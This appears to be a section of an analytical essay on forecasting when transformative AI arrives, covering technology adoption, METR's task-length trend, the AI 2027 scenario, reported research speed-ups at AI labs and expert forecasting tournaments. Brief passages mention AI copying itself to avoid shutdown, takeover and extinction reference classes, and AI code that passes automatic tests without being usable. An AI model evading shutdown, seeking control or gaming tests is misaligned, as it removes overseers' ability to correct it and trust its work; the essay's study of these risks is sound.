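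A guide to the essay, published in September 2025, gives further evidence that even free software spreads slowly. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users were using such models on a given day. Users could select the models from a menu, but most had not changed how they used the product.

Sarma and colleagues classify Narayanan and Kapoor as "economic skeptics", a group whose members may expect AGI soon but doubt that it will quickly transform the economy. The group cites the cost of reorganising firms, shortages of robots and factories, regulation, and resistance from workers and the public. Its members tend to expect the transformation in the 2040s or later.

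### The case that AI will not have to wait

The main objection to comparing AI with these technologies is that they depended on people to put them to use. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, train the managers and persuade the owners to invest. A sufficiently capable AI system could work out how a firm should use it, write and test the software, and teach the staff. It could also invent improvements to itself, as engineers did for motors.

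Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, accepts that general-purpose technologies usually bring change gradually. But he argues that if AI eventually replaces human labour in most fields, the closest comparisons are the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. AI would then belong with the two accelerations described in the previous section rather than with the other technologies on Lipsey's list.

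Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, reached a similar view from the study of productivity. He thinks the First Industrial Revolution mattered most because it brought "the invention of a new method of invention", which raised the rate of technological progress in the long run. AI might do the same by making research more productive. But Crafts also emphasises that productivity grew slowly at first, so the comparison does not imply a sudden boom.

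How much time AI could save depends on what caused the earlier delays. The University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, a summary of Crafts's study, lists gradual improvements to the technology, falling equipment prices and the time firms need to reorganise. AI could plausibly speed up the improvements and much of the reorganisation. It would do less to hasten the replacement of a factory building with twenty years of use left, or to shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. A regulator might also become more cautious if AI systems proposed changes faster than its staff could review them.

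New firms could avoid part of the delay. Much of the gain from electricity came from new plants. Similarly, a company that sells software or legal advice can be built around AI without waiting for machinery to wear out. Its customers would still have to trust it, and in many professions the law would still require a licensed person to approve the work.

The two sides therefore disagree partly about what kind of AI to imagine. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that people must learn to use, while Garfinkel's argument concerns a system that replaces most workers. Both could be right about their own case. The practical question is how long people will use AI as a tool before it replaces most workers, which we cannot determine from comparisons with electricity.

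### Adoption so far

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to a Census Bureau survey that *Fortune* reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect that share to stay flat even though models improved greatly over the period. Firms may not yet have had time to use the latest models, but Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that kind of delay.

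Individuals took up AI much faster than businesses did. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* found that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch. The internet had reached about 20% two years after its first mass-market product, and the personal computer about 20% after three. At work, however, generative AI had spread only about as fast as the personal computer.

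Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison ignores how much people use each technology and what it costs. A household in the early 1980s had to spend thousands of dollars on a computer, while anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free. Bick and colleagues' own figures support the point about use, since AI assisted with only 1% to 5% of all working hours. But the difference in cost weakens the comparison with electricity, because AI spreads through computers and networks that people already own and so needs less rebuilding than the electric motor did. In that respect, it resembles the laser.

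The history of electrification suggests different dates for an AI productivity surge, depending on which of these figures a forecaster uses. Electric motors supplied a quarter of factory power in 1909, ten years before productivity growth took off. If a quarter of businesses using AI in 2026 marks the same point, the surge would start around 2036. But a business counts as a user if it uses AI for anything, whereas the figure for motors measures how much of the work they did. The share of working hours spent using AI is a closer equivalent. That share was 1% to 5% in 2024, similar to electricity's share of factory power in 1899 or earlier, which puts the surge in about 2044 or later. Productivity growth took off 36 years after the first electric factory, and counting 36 years from ChatGPT's launch gives 2058.

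These dates would mark the beginning of a productivity boom, and probably a modest one. Even in the 1920s, productivity in the American private economy as a whole rose by only about 22% over the decade, or 2% a year. (This measure allows for capital as well as labour.)

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies are the best place to look for evidence that AI can shorten the process, because if AI has sped up invention anywhere, it should have done so there first. They know the technology better than anyone, can use new models before the public, and need no regulator's permission to let a model write code.

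In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not accelerated significantly. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal index of AI capability had kept rising at a steady rate. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, in *Decrypt*, adds that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

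The 88% figure helps explain how AI could write most of the code without speeding up progress much. Suppose every code change used to take the same amount of human time, and AI now handles 12% alone but saves no time on the rest. Programmers would then get through their work only 14% faster. AI surely saves some time on the other changes too, but research also involves choosing experiments and waiting for training runs to finish, which faster coding does not shorten.

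By contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. *The News International* reported his comments, from an interview published on 29 November, in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

The two statements may be compatible. If new ideas get harder to find, as in the growth models Davidson used, progress would slow without AI. A steady rate could then mean that AI was already contributing a lot. The situation may also have changed between October and late November. But the October report is based on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu gave no number, and an executive has reasons to describe the company's products as powerful. On this evidence, AI had become an important tool for AI research by late 2026 without clearly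 making it faster.

This slightly favours Narayanan and Kapoor, because some bottlenecks survive even where a technology has spread quickly and its users are experts. But those bottlenecks might not survive a system able to handle the other 88% of code changes.

### Economic effects and capability

Earlier technologies are a reasonable guide to how soon AI will affect productivity, profits and employment, as long as people still have to reorganise their work around it. They give a forecaster good reason to doubt that a model released in 2027 will double the rate of economic growth by 2029. They are a weaker guide for work that AI can do from start to finish, and weakest for firms that employ hardly anyone.

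The adoption histories of steam, electricity and computers are no guide to when researchers will build AGI. The history of electrification, for example, shows how long factories took to use motors that already worked. In 1900 motors supplied little of America's factory power, but that was no reason to expect engineers to stop improving them. Similarly, the flat 37% in McKinsey's survey is evidence about companies, not evidence against a forecast of AGI by 2030.

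Slow adoption could indirectly slow the growth of AI capability. Developers fund larger training runs partly with customers' spending on AI and partly with money from investors who expect that spending to grow. If businesses find AI slow to pay off, that funding could shrink. A forecaster who expects slow adoption should therefore also be less confident that training compute will keep growing fivefold a year.

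How much weight the comparison deserves depends on the definition of the event being forecast. If transformative AI is defined by its effects, it arrives only when those effects occur, so a forecast has to include the full delay in adoption. Adoption delays matter much less under Karnofsky's definition and hardly at all for AGI, for which a record of what AI systems can do is more useful than a record of how many firms have bought them.

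## Extending the trend in the length of tasks AI can do

The best-known record of what AI systems can do is a graph from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It plots the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. If the trend continued, AI would by the end of the decade carry out projects that take a person a month.

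Growth has since been faster. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models reach task lengths of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the length doubles about every 3.6 months. That length was about an hour in March 2025, so the earlier trend of doubling every seven months would have predicted only seven hours by November 2026.

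### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the value of t at which the chance of success is one half.

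A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent with that horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in 2025. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

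The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was only 25 minutes. If success falls equally steeply with task length for the newest models, a 27-hour horizon implies that their horizon at 80% success is about five hours and that they complete about 18% of month-long tasks.

Estimates for long tasks are much less certain than those for short ones. The suite METR used before November had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In a separate analysis of its modelling choices,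 METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would lower its recent horizon estimates by up to 35%.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift forecast dates by only about four months at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

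### What the tasks leave out

METR needs tasks that a computer can score, so it chooses self-contained ones with clear instructions and success criteria. Most real jobs require knowledge of earlier conversations, colleagues' preferences or an existing codebase. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer rather than by an experienced employee.

Automatic scoring also overstates what the models can do. According to METR's summaries of its research, AI systems often write code that passes automatic tests but isn't ready to use because of poor quality, poor formatting or missing tests. In the same summaries, horizons on nine benchmarks in other fields, including mathematics, robotics and self-driving, grew at rates broadly similar to the original seven-month doubling. But METR expects the length of the horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude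 across all economically valuable tasks.

The November update included some work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for forecasts because choosing a research direction is closer to these tasks than to fixing a program.

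Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with data that OpenAI and Google had released about research work inside the companies. At 80% success, horizons inferred from METR's measurements were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, real research work would stay about 18 months behind METR's tasks. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, and forecasters won't be able to date automated research by applying a fixed correction to METR's horizons.

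### From 27 hours to a date

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. A year is about 2,000 hours, or 6.2 doublings. The next table shows how many months after November 2026 the 50% success horizon would reach various lengths. In the two columns where the doubling time changes, it starts at 3.6 months.

| Time horizon | Doubles every 7 months | Each doubling takes 10% longer | Doubles every 3.6 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
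|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 18 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Six months (1,000 hours) | 36 | 23 | 19 | 15 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 43 | 29 | 22 | 17 |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | 67 | 53 | 34 | 23 |

On all of these curves, AI would become able to do month-long tasks between the summer of 2027 and the summer of 2028, and ten-year tasks between late 2028 and mid-2032. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would add about 2.5 doublings if the ratio between GPT-5's time horizons at those two success rates still holds. That would delay the dates by nine months at the faster constant rate and 17 months at the slower one.

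The forecaster has to choose a row and a column, and the measurements leave a lot of freedom in each choice. Growth from one hour to 27 in 20 months fits a constant doubling time of 4.2 months. It also fits, equally well, a first doubling of 5.1 months with each later doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The first curve reaches year-long tasks 26 months from now, and the second in 15.

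METR prefers an exponential curve because it fit the data on models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing. METR acknowledges that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The data are therefore poor evidence against a ceiling far above the length of tasks AI can do today.

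Since that test, the doubling time has shortened. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This could be the start of an accelerating curve or a single change of pace. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, presented the single change as more likely. Developers were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The analysis forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training used a sizeable share of developers' compute. The November figure does not show that slowdown yet.

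Measuring tasks by how long they take humans may distort the shape of the trend. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. That may explain some of the earlier growth, but it can't explain the growth from 1 hour to 27 hours, because difficulty rises steadily with length in that range.

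*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes defining a model's horizon as the longest task on which it is more reliable than the people METR tested, because people also fail more often on long tasks. In METR's data, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months by this measure and every 6.8 months by METR's own measure over the same period. The difference supports Lewis's (2026) claim in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, so the shape of a curve may reflect the measure more than the ability.

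### The curve in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, relied on an accelerating curve for the length of tasks AI can do. The forecasting group has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. In the scenario, by March 2027 AI could complete software tasks that take people years, with 80% reliability. The group used this ability as its threshold for an AI that could take over the coding in AI research.

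The forecast behind the scenario gave a little under half of its probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, all the later ones together take only nine times as long:

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 10T months, wherever it starts. With a first doubling of 3.6 months, that takes three years.

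In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the forecast, arguing that the authors had assumed an accelerating curve on thin evidence and that this curve determined the result. Even an absurdly short starting horizon hardly delayed the date under that curve, so the measurements meant to support the forecast had little influence on it.

The authors accepted some of titotal's corrections and revised their model, but they defended acceleration as plausible. Going from one-month to two-month projects may require fewer new skills than going from one day to two, and an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. These are reasons to expect acceleration at some point, but they don't show that it had begun by 2025 or that the rate should be 10% per doubling. A constant doubling time is also an assumption, though, and a forecast that kept it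 at seven months would have been less accurate since then.

The curve in *AI 2027* was too steep. It put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5's was only 25 minutes that August. If the estimate of five hours for today's best models is right, the longest horizon so far would be about a year behind the scenario. Naam's ratios also imply that the horizons in *AI 2027* were about three times as long as those inferred from METR's measurements.

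### The revised dates

The group's forecasts moved later after 2025 and have now moved earlier again. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, gave an even chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. Roughly, this means AI that a company would rather rely on alone for research than employ the best human researchers without AI. In November, Lifland and colleagues all thought such a system likely to arrive during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

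Their main reason was an estimate of the speed of AI progress rather than of task length. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Under the most aggressive version of their own model, the chance of such a speed-up by then had been less than 4%.

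They tried several ways of extending the new evidence.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their main model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's skill at choosing research | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

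All four methods start from recent conditions at one company, so their agreement to within 16 months provides less confirmation than it may seem to. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations.

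Google DeepMind had reported no significant acceleration the month before. The companies may differ in how much they have sped up, or only in how they measure progress. A twofold speed-up at one company justifies giving more probability to 2027 and 2028. But it only weakly supports making 2027 the most likely year, because results three months after the same group last updated its model differed so much from the model's predictions. A simpler model by a METR researcher, included in METR's research notes, predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

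### How long a task has to be

The ability to complete long software tasks is at best a sign that AI is close to automating scientific research. Reaching any of these horizons would not by definition make AI transformative.

One argument for a threshold of about a month is that large projects consist of smaller ones. If people can divide a year's work into month-long pieces and check each piece, an AI with a one-month horizon may be enough. This argument is harder to apply to METR's tasks, however, because METR's definition excludes anything people could trivially split up. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. A year of that kind of work may require a year-long horizon. Using a one-year threshold instead of a one-month threshold adds 13 months to the forecast at the faster rate and 25 at the slower one.

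*METR Time Horizons* estimated that AI would double the speed of AI research when it reached a horizon of six months. If METR's assessment of Anthropic is right, AI has roughly doubled the speed of research there while public models had a horizon of 27 hours. Anthropic may use stronger models internally, but six months of work is 37 times as long as 27 hours. Either the threshold was much too high or the assessment overstates the speed-up.

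Sarma and colleagues proposed a lower threshold for a different purpose, suggesting that governments should rethink forecasts of late AGI once AI can complete multiweek software projects on its own. In April 2026, METR reported early results in which AI agents completed coding tasks that would take people weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. But measured horizons were still far below a week of work. Both findings can hold because a model can complete some weeks-long tasks before it completes half of them, and rebuilding an existing program gives it an unusually clear target. A government using this threshold would have had to decide which of the two findings to base its decision on.

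### If growth in computing power slows

Time horizons and computing power have grown together, so a slowdown in one could slow the other. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled this link. They assume that horizons depend on effective compute, and that the pace of algorithmic progress depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. Since horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies

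future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute grows half as fast, measured on a logarithmic scale, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

The researchers tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. Straight lines with the same slope, one for each model family and benchmark, explained 91% of the remaining variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The points levelled off slightly for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive.

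They then used OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under this projection, AI reaches 50% success on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. It reaches 80% success seven years later than under the simple trend, because more of the growth has to happen after the slowdown.

Those delays are now too long for the 50% horizon, which has grown much faster than the model's seven-month trend. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months until the start of 2028 and every 7.2 months after that, AI will reach one-month tasks before the slowdown. It will reach year-long tasks in mid-2029, nine months later than it would have without the slowdown, and ten-year tasks in mid-2031, 21 months later.

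The faster growth is also a problem for the model because compute growth would have had to roughly double to halve the doubling time, and the known training runs show nothing like that. Reinforcement learning may have changed how much each unit of compute contributes. AI may also be doing some of the research, which the model excludes by treating compute for experiments as the only constraint on better algorithms. That exclusion no longer holds at Anthropic if METR is right about the company.

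### Trends that continued and trends that broke

Some exponential trends in computing have lasted much longer than others. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for half a century. The clock speed of processors rose about 600-fold between 1978 and 2002, but only about doubled over the next two decades because faster chips ran too hot. Someone looking at the two curves in 2002 could not have told from their shapes which was about to flatten.

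In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested extrapolation on the costs of 53 technologies. Costs often fell exponentially, but forecast errors grew with the length of the forecast, consistent with a random walk around a steady trend. This supports extending a trend for a short time with wide margins of error. It is less helpful for predicting the length of tasks AI can do, because task length is a different kind of quantity from cost and most of the 53 technologies improved far more slowly.

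AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends, many of them covering centuries, and found ten events that each clearly advanced a trend by more than 100 years of progress at its previous rate. The first nuclear weapons did this for explosive power per kilogram. AI Impacts had sought out trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so jumps would be rarer in a random sample. The study also counted only upward breaks, so its figures don't measure how often trends level off.

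Without a good sample of trends that levelled off, a forecaster could use Gott's formula to estimate from the trend's age how likely it is to end soon. METR's record begins in 2019, which gives a 19% chance that exponential growth ends within the 22 months needed to reach year-long tasks. The faster growth began around 2024, which gives a 39% chance that it ends in that time. The estimate depends on the start date chosen for the trend, the same problem that arose with the failures.

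In judging whether the trend will continue, knowing what drives it should count for more than knowing how long it has lasted. Engineers could see the heat problem coming for processors, and investors can see that the cost of training runs cannot keep growing at its recent pace. But few older technologies could contribute to their own improvement as directly as AI can. This makes an acceleration more plausible than the history of transistors or clock speeds would suggest, while the cost of compute makes a slowdown more plausible after about 2028. A forecaster who takes both possibilities seriously should spread her probability for when AI can do year-long tasks well beyond the table's range of early 2028 to mid-2030.

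## Where superforecasters and AI specialists part ways, and who has been right so far

Every method of predicting when transformative AI will arrive depends on judgement, such as how hard AGI looked in 1956 or how long a trend will last. AI specialists have reason to be trusted on such questions because they know the technology, and superforecasters because they have a better record than most people on questions about politics and economics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought both groups together in a tournament and gave them four months to persuade each other, but hardly anyone changed their mind.

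### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI and other possible threats to humanity. (Some of the institute's later posts swap the two numbers.) The tournament had four stages and rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

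The specialists thought dramatic developments in AI seven to nine times as likely as the superforecasters did. In the next table, the extinction figures come from a summary on the reference site Longterm Wiki. The growth figures are from an analysis by Rose Hadshar and the institute, and the AGI figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

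| Event | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| World output grows more than 15% in one year before 2100 | 2.75% | 19% |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists | 1% | 9% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that the lack of movement in forecasts would be puzzling if participants had been updating carefully on evidence. They suspect that people sought to confirm what they already believed, especially on distant questions, because nobody could soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

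But careful reasoners can also fail to converge. The two startup investors read the same accounts and still ended at 0.8% and 45% because they started far apart. Four months of discussion produced many arguments about the end of the century but very little new evidence. Different priors could explain why neither group changed its mind, though they don't explain why the worried participants misjudged other people's views.

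Superforecasters don't all agree about AI either. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* compared the tournament's results with those of Samotsvety, another group of skilled forecasters, and thought they differed enough to suggest a real disagreement. The commenter guessed that Samotsvety's members had thought about AI for longer and knew more about it.

### Similar inputs, different conclusions

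Hadshar's analysis helps show where the disagreement lies. In 2023 Epoch AI released an interactive model similar to Cotra's, but it estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws, the measured relationships between an AI model's compute and its performance. Hadshar replaced Epoch AI's figures for spending and algorithms with the tournament's forecasts.

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Specialists |
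|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run at the start | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Growth in that cost per year | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Gain from algorithms per year | 1.6× to 4.5× | 1.2× to 1.6× | 1.4× to 1.7× |
| Transformative AI by 2070, from the model | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Transformative AI by 2070, asked directly | – | 3.75% | 16% |

With the superforecasters' own inputs, the model gave a probability of transformative AI 14 times as high as their direct answer. For the specialists, the ratio was four. Someone who thinks transformative AI is impossible if the model is wrong should answer with the model's result multiplied by the weight they give the model. The direct answers therefore imply a weight of at most 7% for the superforecasters and at most 25% for the specialists. The two groups disagreed moderately about spending and algorithms,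 and much more about how much weight to give a calculation of this kind.

Part of the gap between the model and the direct answers may come from definitions. The model estimates when developers could train a transformative system, while the survey question required world output to grow by more than 15% in a year. A forecaster could expect developers to reach that point without expecting such growth. The superforecasters' small probabilities also seem to have been fairly imprecise, since they gave 3.75% for 2070 after giving only 2.75% for 2100 in the main tournament.

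The participants' inputs now look too low. Even at the top of their range, the cost of a training run grows from $35 million to only about half a billion dollars by 2050. Anthropic spent nearly twenty times that on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, although not on a single run. In their written reasons, the participants relied heavily on base rates. One team noted that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years, and that rapid gains in efficiency "usually revert to the mean".

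### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time for each question. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists concerned about AI (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had suggested the concerned participants. Over eight weeks the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

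Both the sceptics and the concerned group estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because the public and policymakers had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, which was news from outside the project rather than an argument the sceptics had made.

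Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely this century. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%.

Participants also searched for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which take up most public debate about AI, were weak cruxes.

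That result makes sense given how far apart the groups were. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a forecaster would need evidence about 200 times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't, and few findings before 2030 could be that decisive.

The two groups also seem to have disagreed about the burden of proof, with the sceptics wanting evidence that AI was dangerous and the concerned group wanting evidence that it was safe. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. They would become more worried if AI were shown to seek power or if new lethal technologies appeared. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Their most important cruxes were about whether researchers were learning to make AI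 safe.

The groups were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being within a thousand years. But the concerned group put most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole millennium. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

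### Reference classes for catastrophe

Either starting point can be based on observed frequencies. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected past cases that superhuman AI might resemble and recorded how often each kind ended badly.

| Reference class | Bad outcome | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | Another species goes extinct | 0% to 67% | 6.7% |
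| Inventions that seemed threatening | Human extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Serious defect | 0% to 59% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Human extinction | 0% to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids | Human extinction | 0% to 0.06% | 0.005% |

The first row shows the concerned group's comparison. The last row suits a sceptic who sees AI as one more thing that people have said might kill everyone. The two rows' averages differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

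Each row's estimate depends on how its class is counted. Large animals often went extinct soon after people arrived, but most newly evolved species had no such effect, so the result depends on whether humans are treated as typical. The averaging method matters too, since a geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few high values, lowers the first row from 6.7% to 0.5%.

The row for inventions has the same problem as the count of attempts to build AGI. No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimates depend entirely on the Jeffreys prior and the number of inventions. Freitas-Groff's figures imply about 81 threatening inventions when counted separately, which gives 0.6%, and about seven when grouped into categories, which gives 6.3%. Laplace's rule would roughly double both estimates.

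Together, the classes gave him a prior of between 0.01% and about 17% for human extinction by 2070, and a range of 5% to 60% for the share of humanity's resources that AI would control. The sceptics' 0.12% is well within the extinction range and the concerned group's 20% is just above it, though their question also covered collapse and allowed thirty more years. Given these priors, the concerned group needs additional evidence that AI is unusually dangerous, or a reason to prefer the comparison with species over the others.

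Critics call this "reference class tennis" because each side can keep answering with a different class. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. That helps people understand a disagreement but doesn't resolve it, since the participants in the institute's project already knew which comparison the other side preferred.

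He also estimated that between 1% and 18% of major inventions turn out to be transformative. The upper end is close to the 17% from the list of general-purpose technologies, and it depends just as much on which inventions seem major enough to count.

### How survey wording moves the date

Surveys avoid the choice of reference class by asking many specialists for a date, but small changes in wording then change the answers a lot. The best-known example comes from the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years. Machines that were better at every task should be able to do every job, since a job is a collection of tasks.

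The gap may come from the wording of the questions, because "task" makes people think of things a computer might soon do, while "occupation" makes them think of surgeons and plumbers. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap partly by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That explanation is less likely, because both questions were about what machines could do, and respondents were instructed to "think feasibility, not adoption".

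The format of the question also matters. According to AI Impacts, half of the participants gave the number of years until the chance of such machines reached 10%, 50% and 90%, while the other half gave the probability for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. That is about as large as the 13-year fall in the median between 2022 and 2023, although framing can't explain the fall if both surveys used the same formats.

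The researchers arrived at 2047 by fitting a smooth curve to each of 1,714 responses and averaging the curves, so the date may not match any respondent's answer. If someone gives a 30% chance within 40 years, for example, their median date has to be read off the fitted curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement.

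Surveys also set different thresholds. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That is much easier than outperforming everyone at everything, so its dates and Grace's can't be treated as one series.

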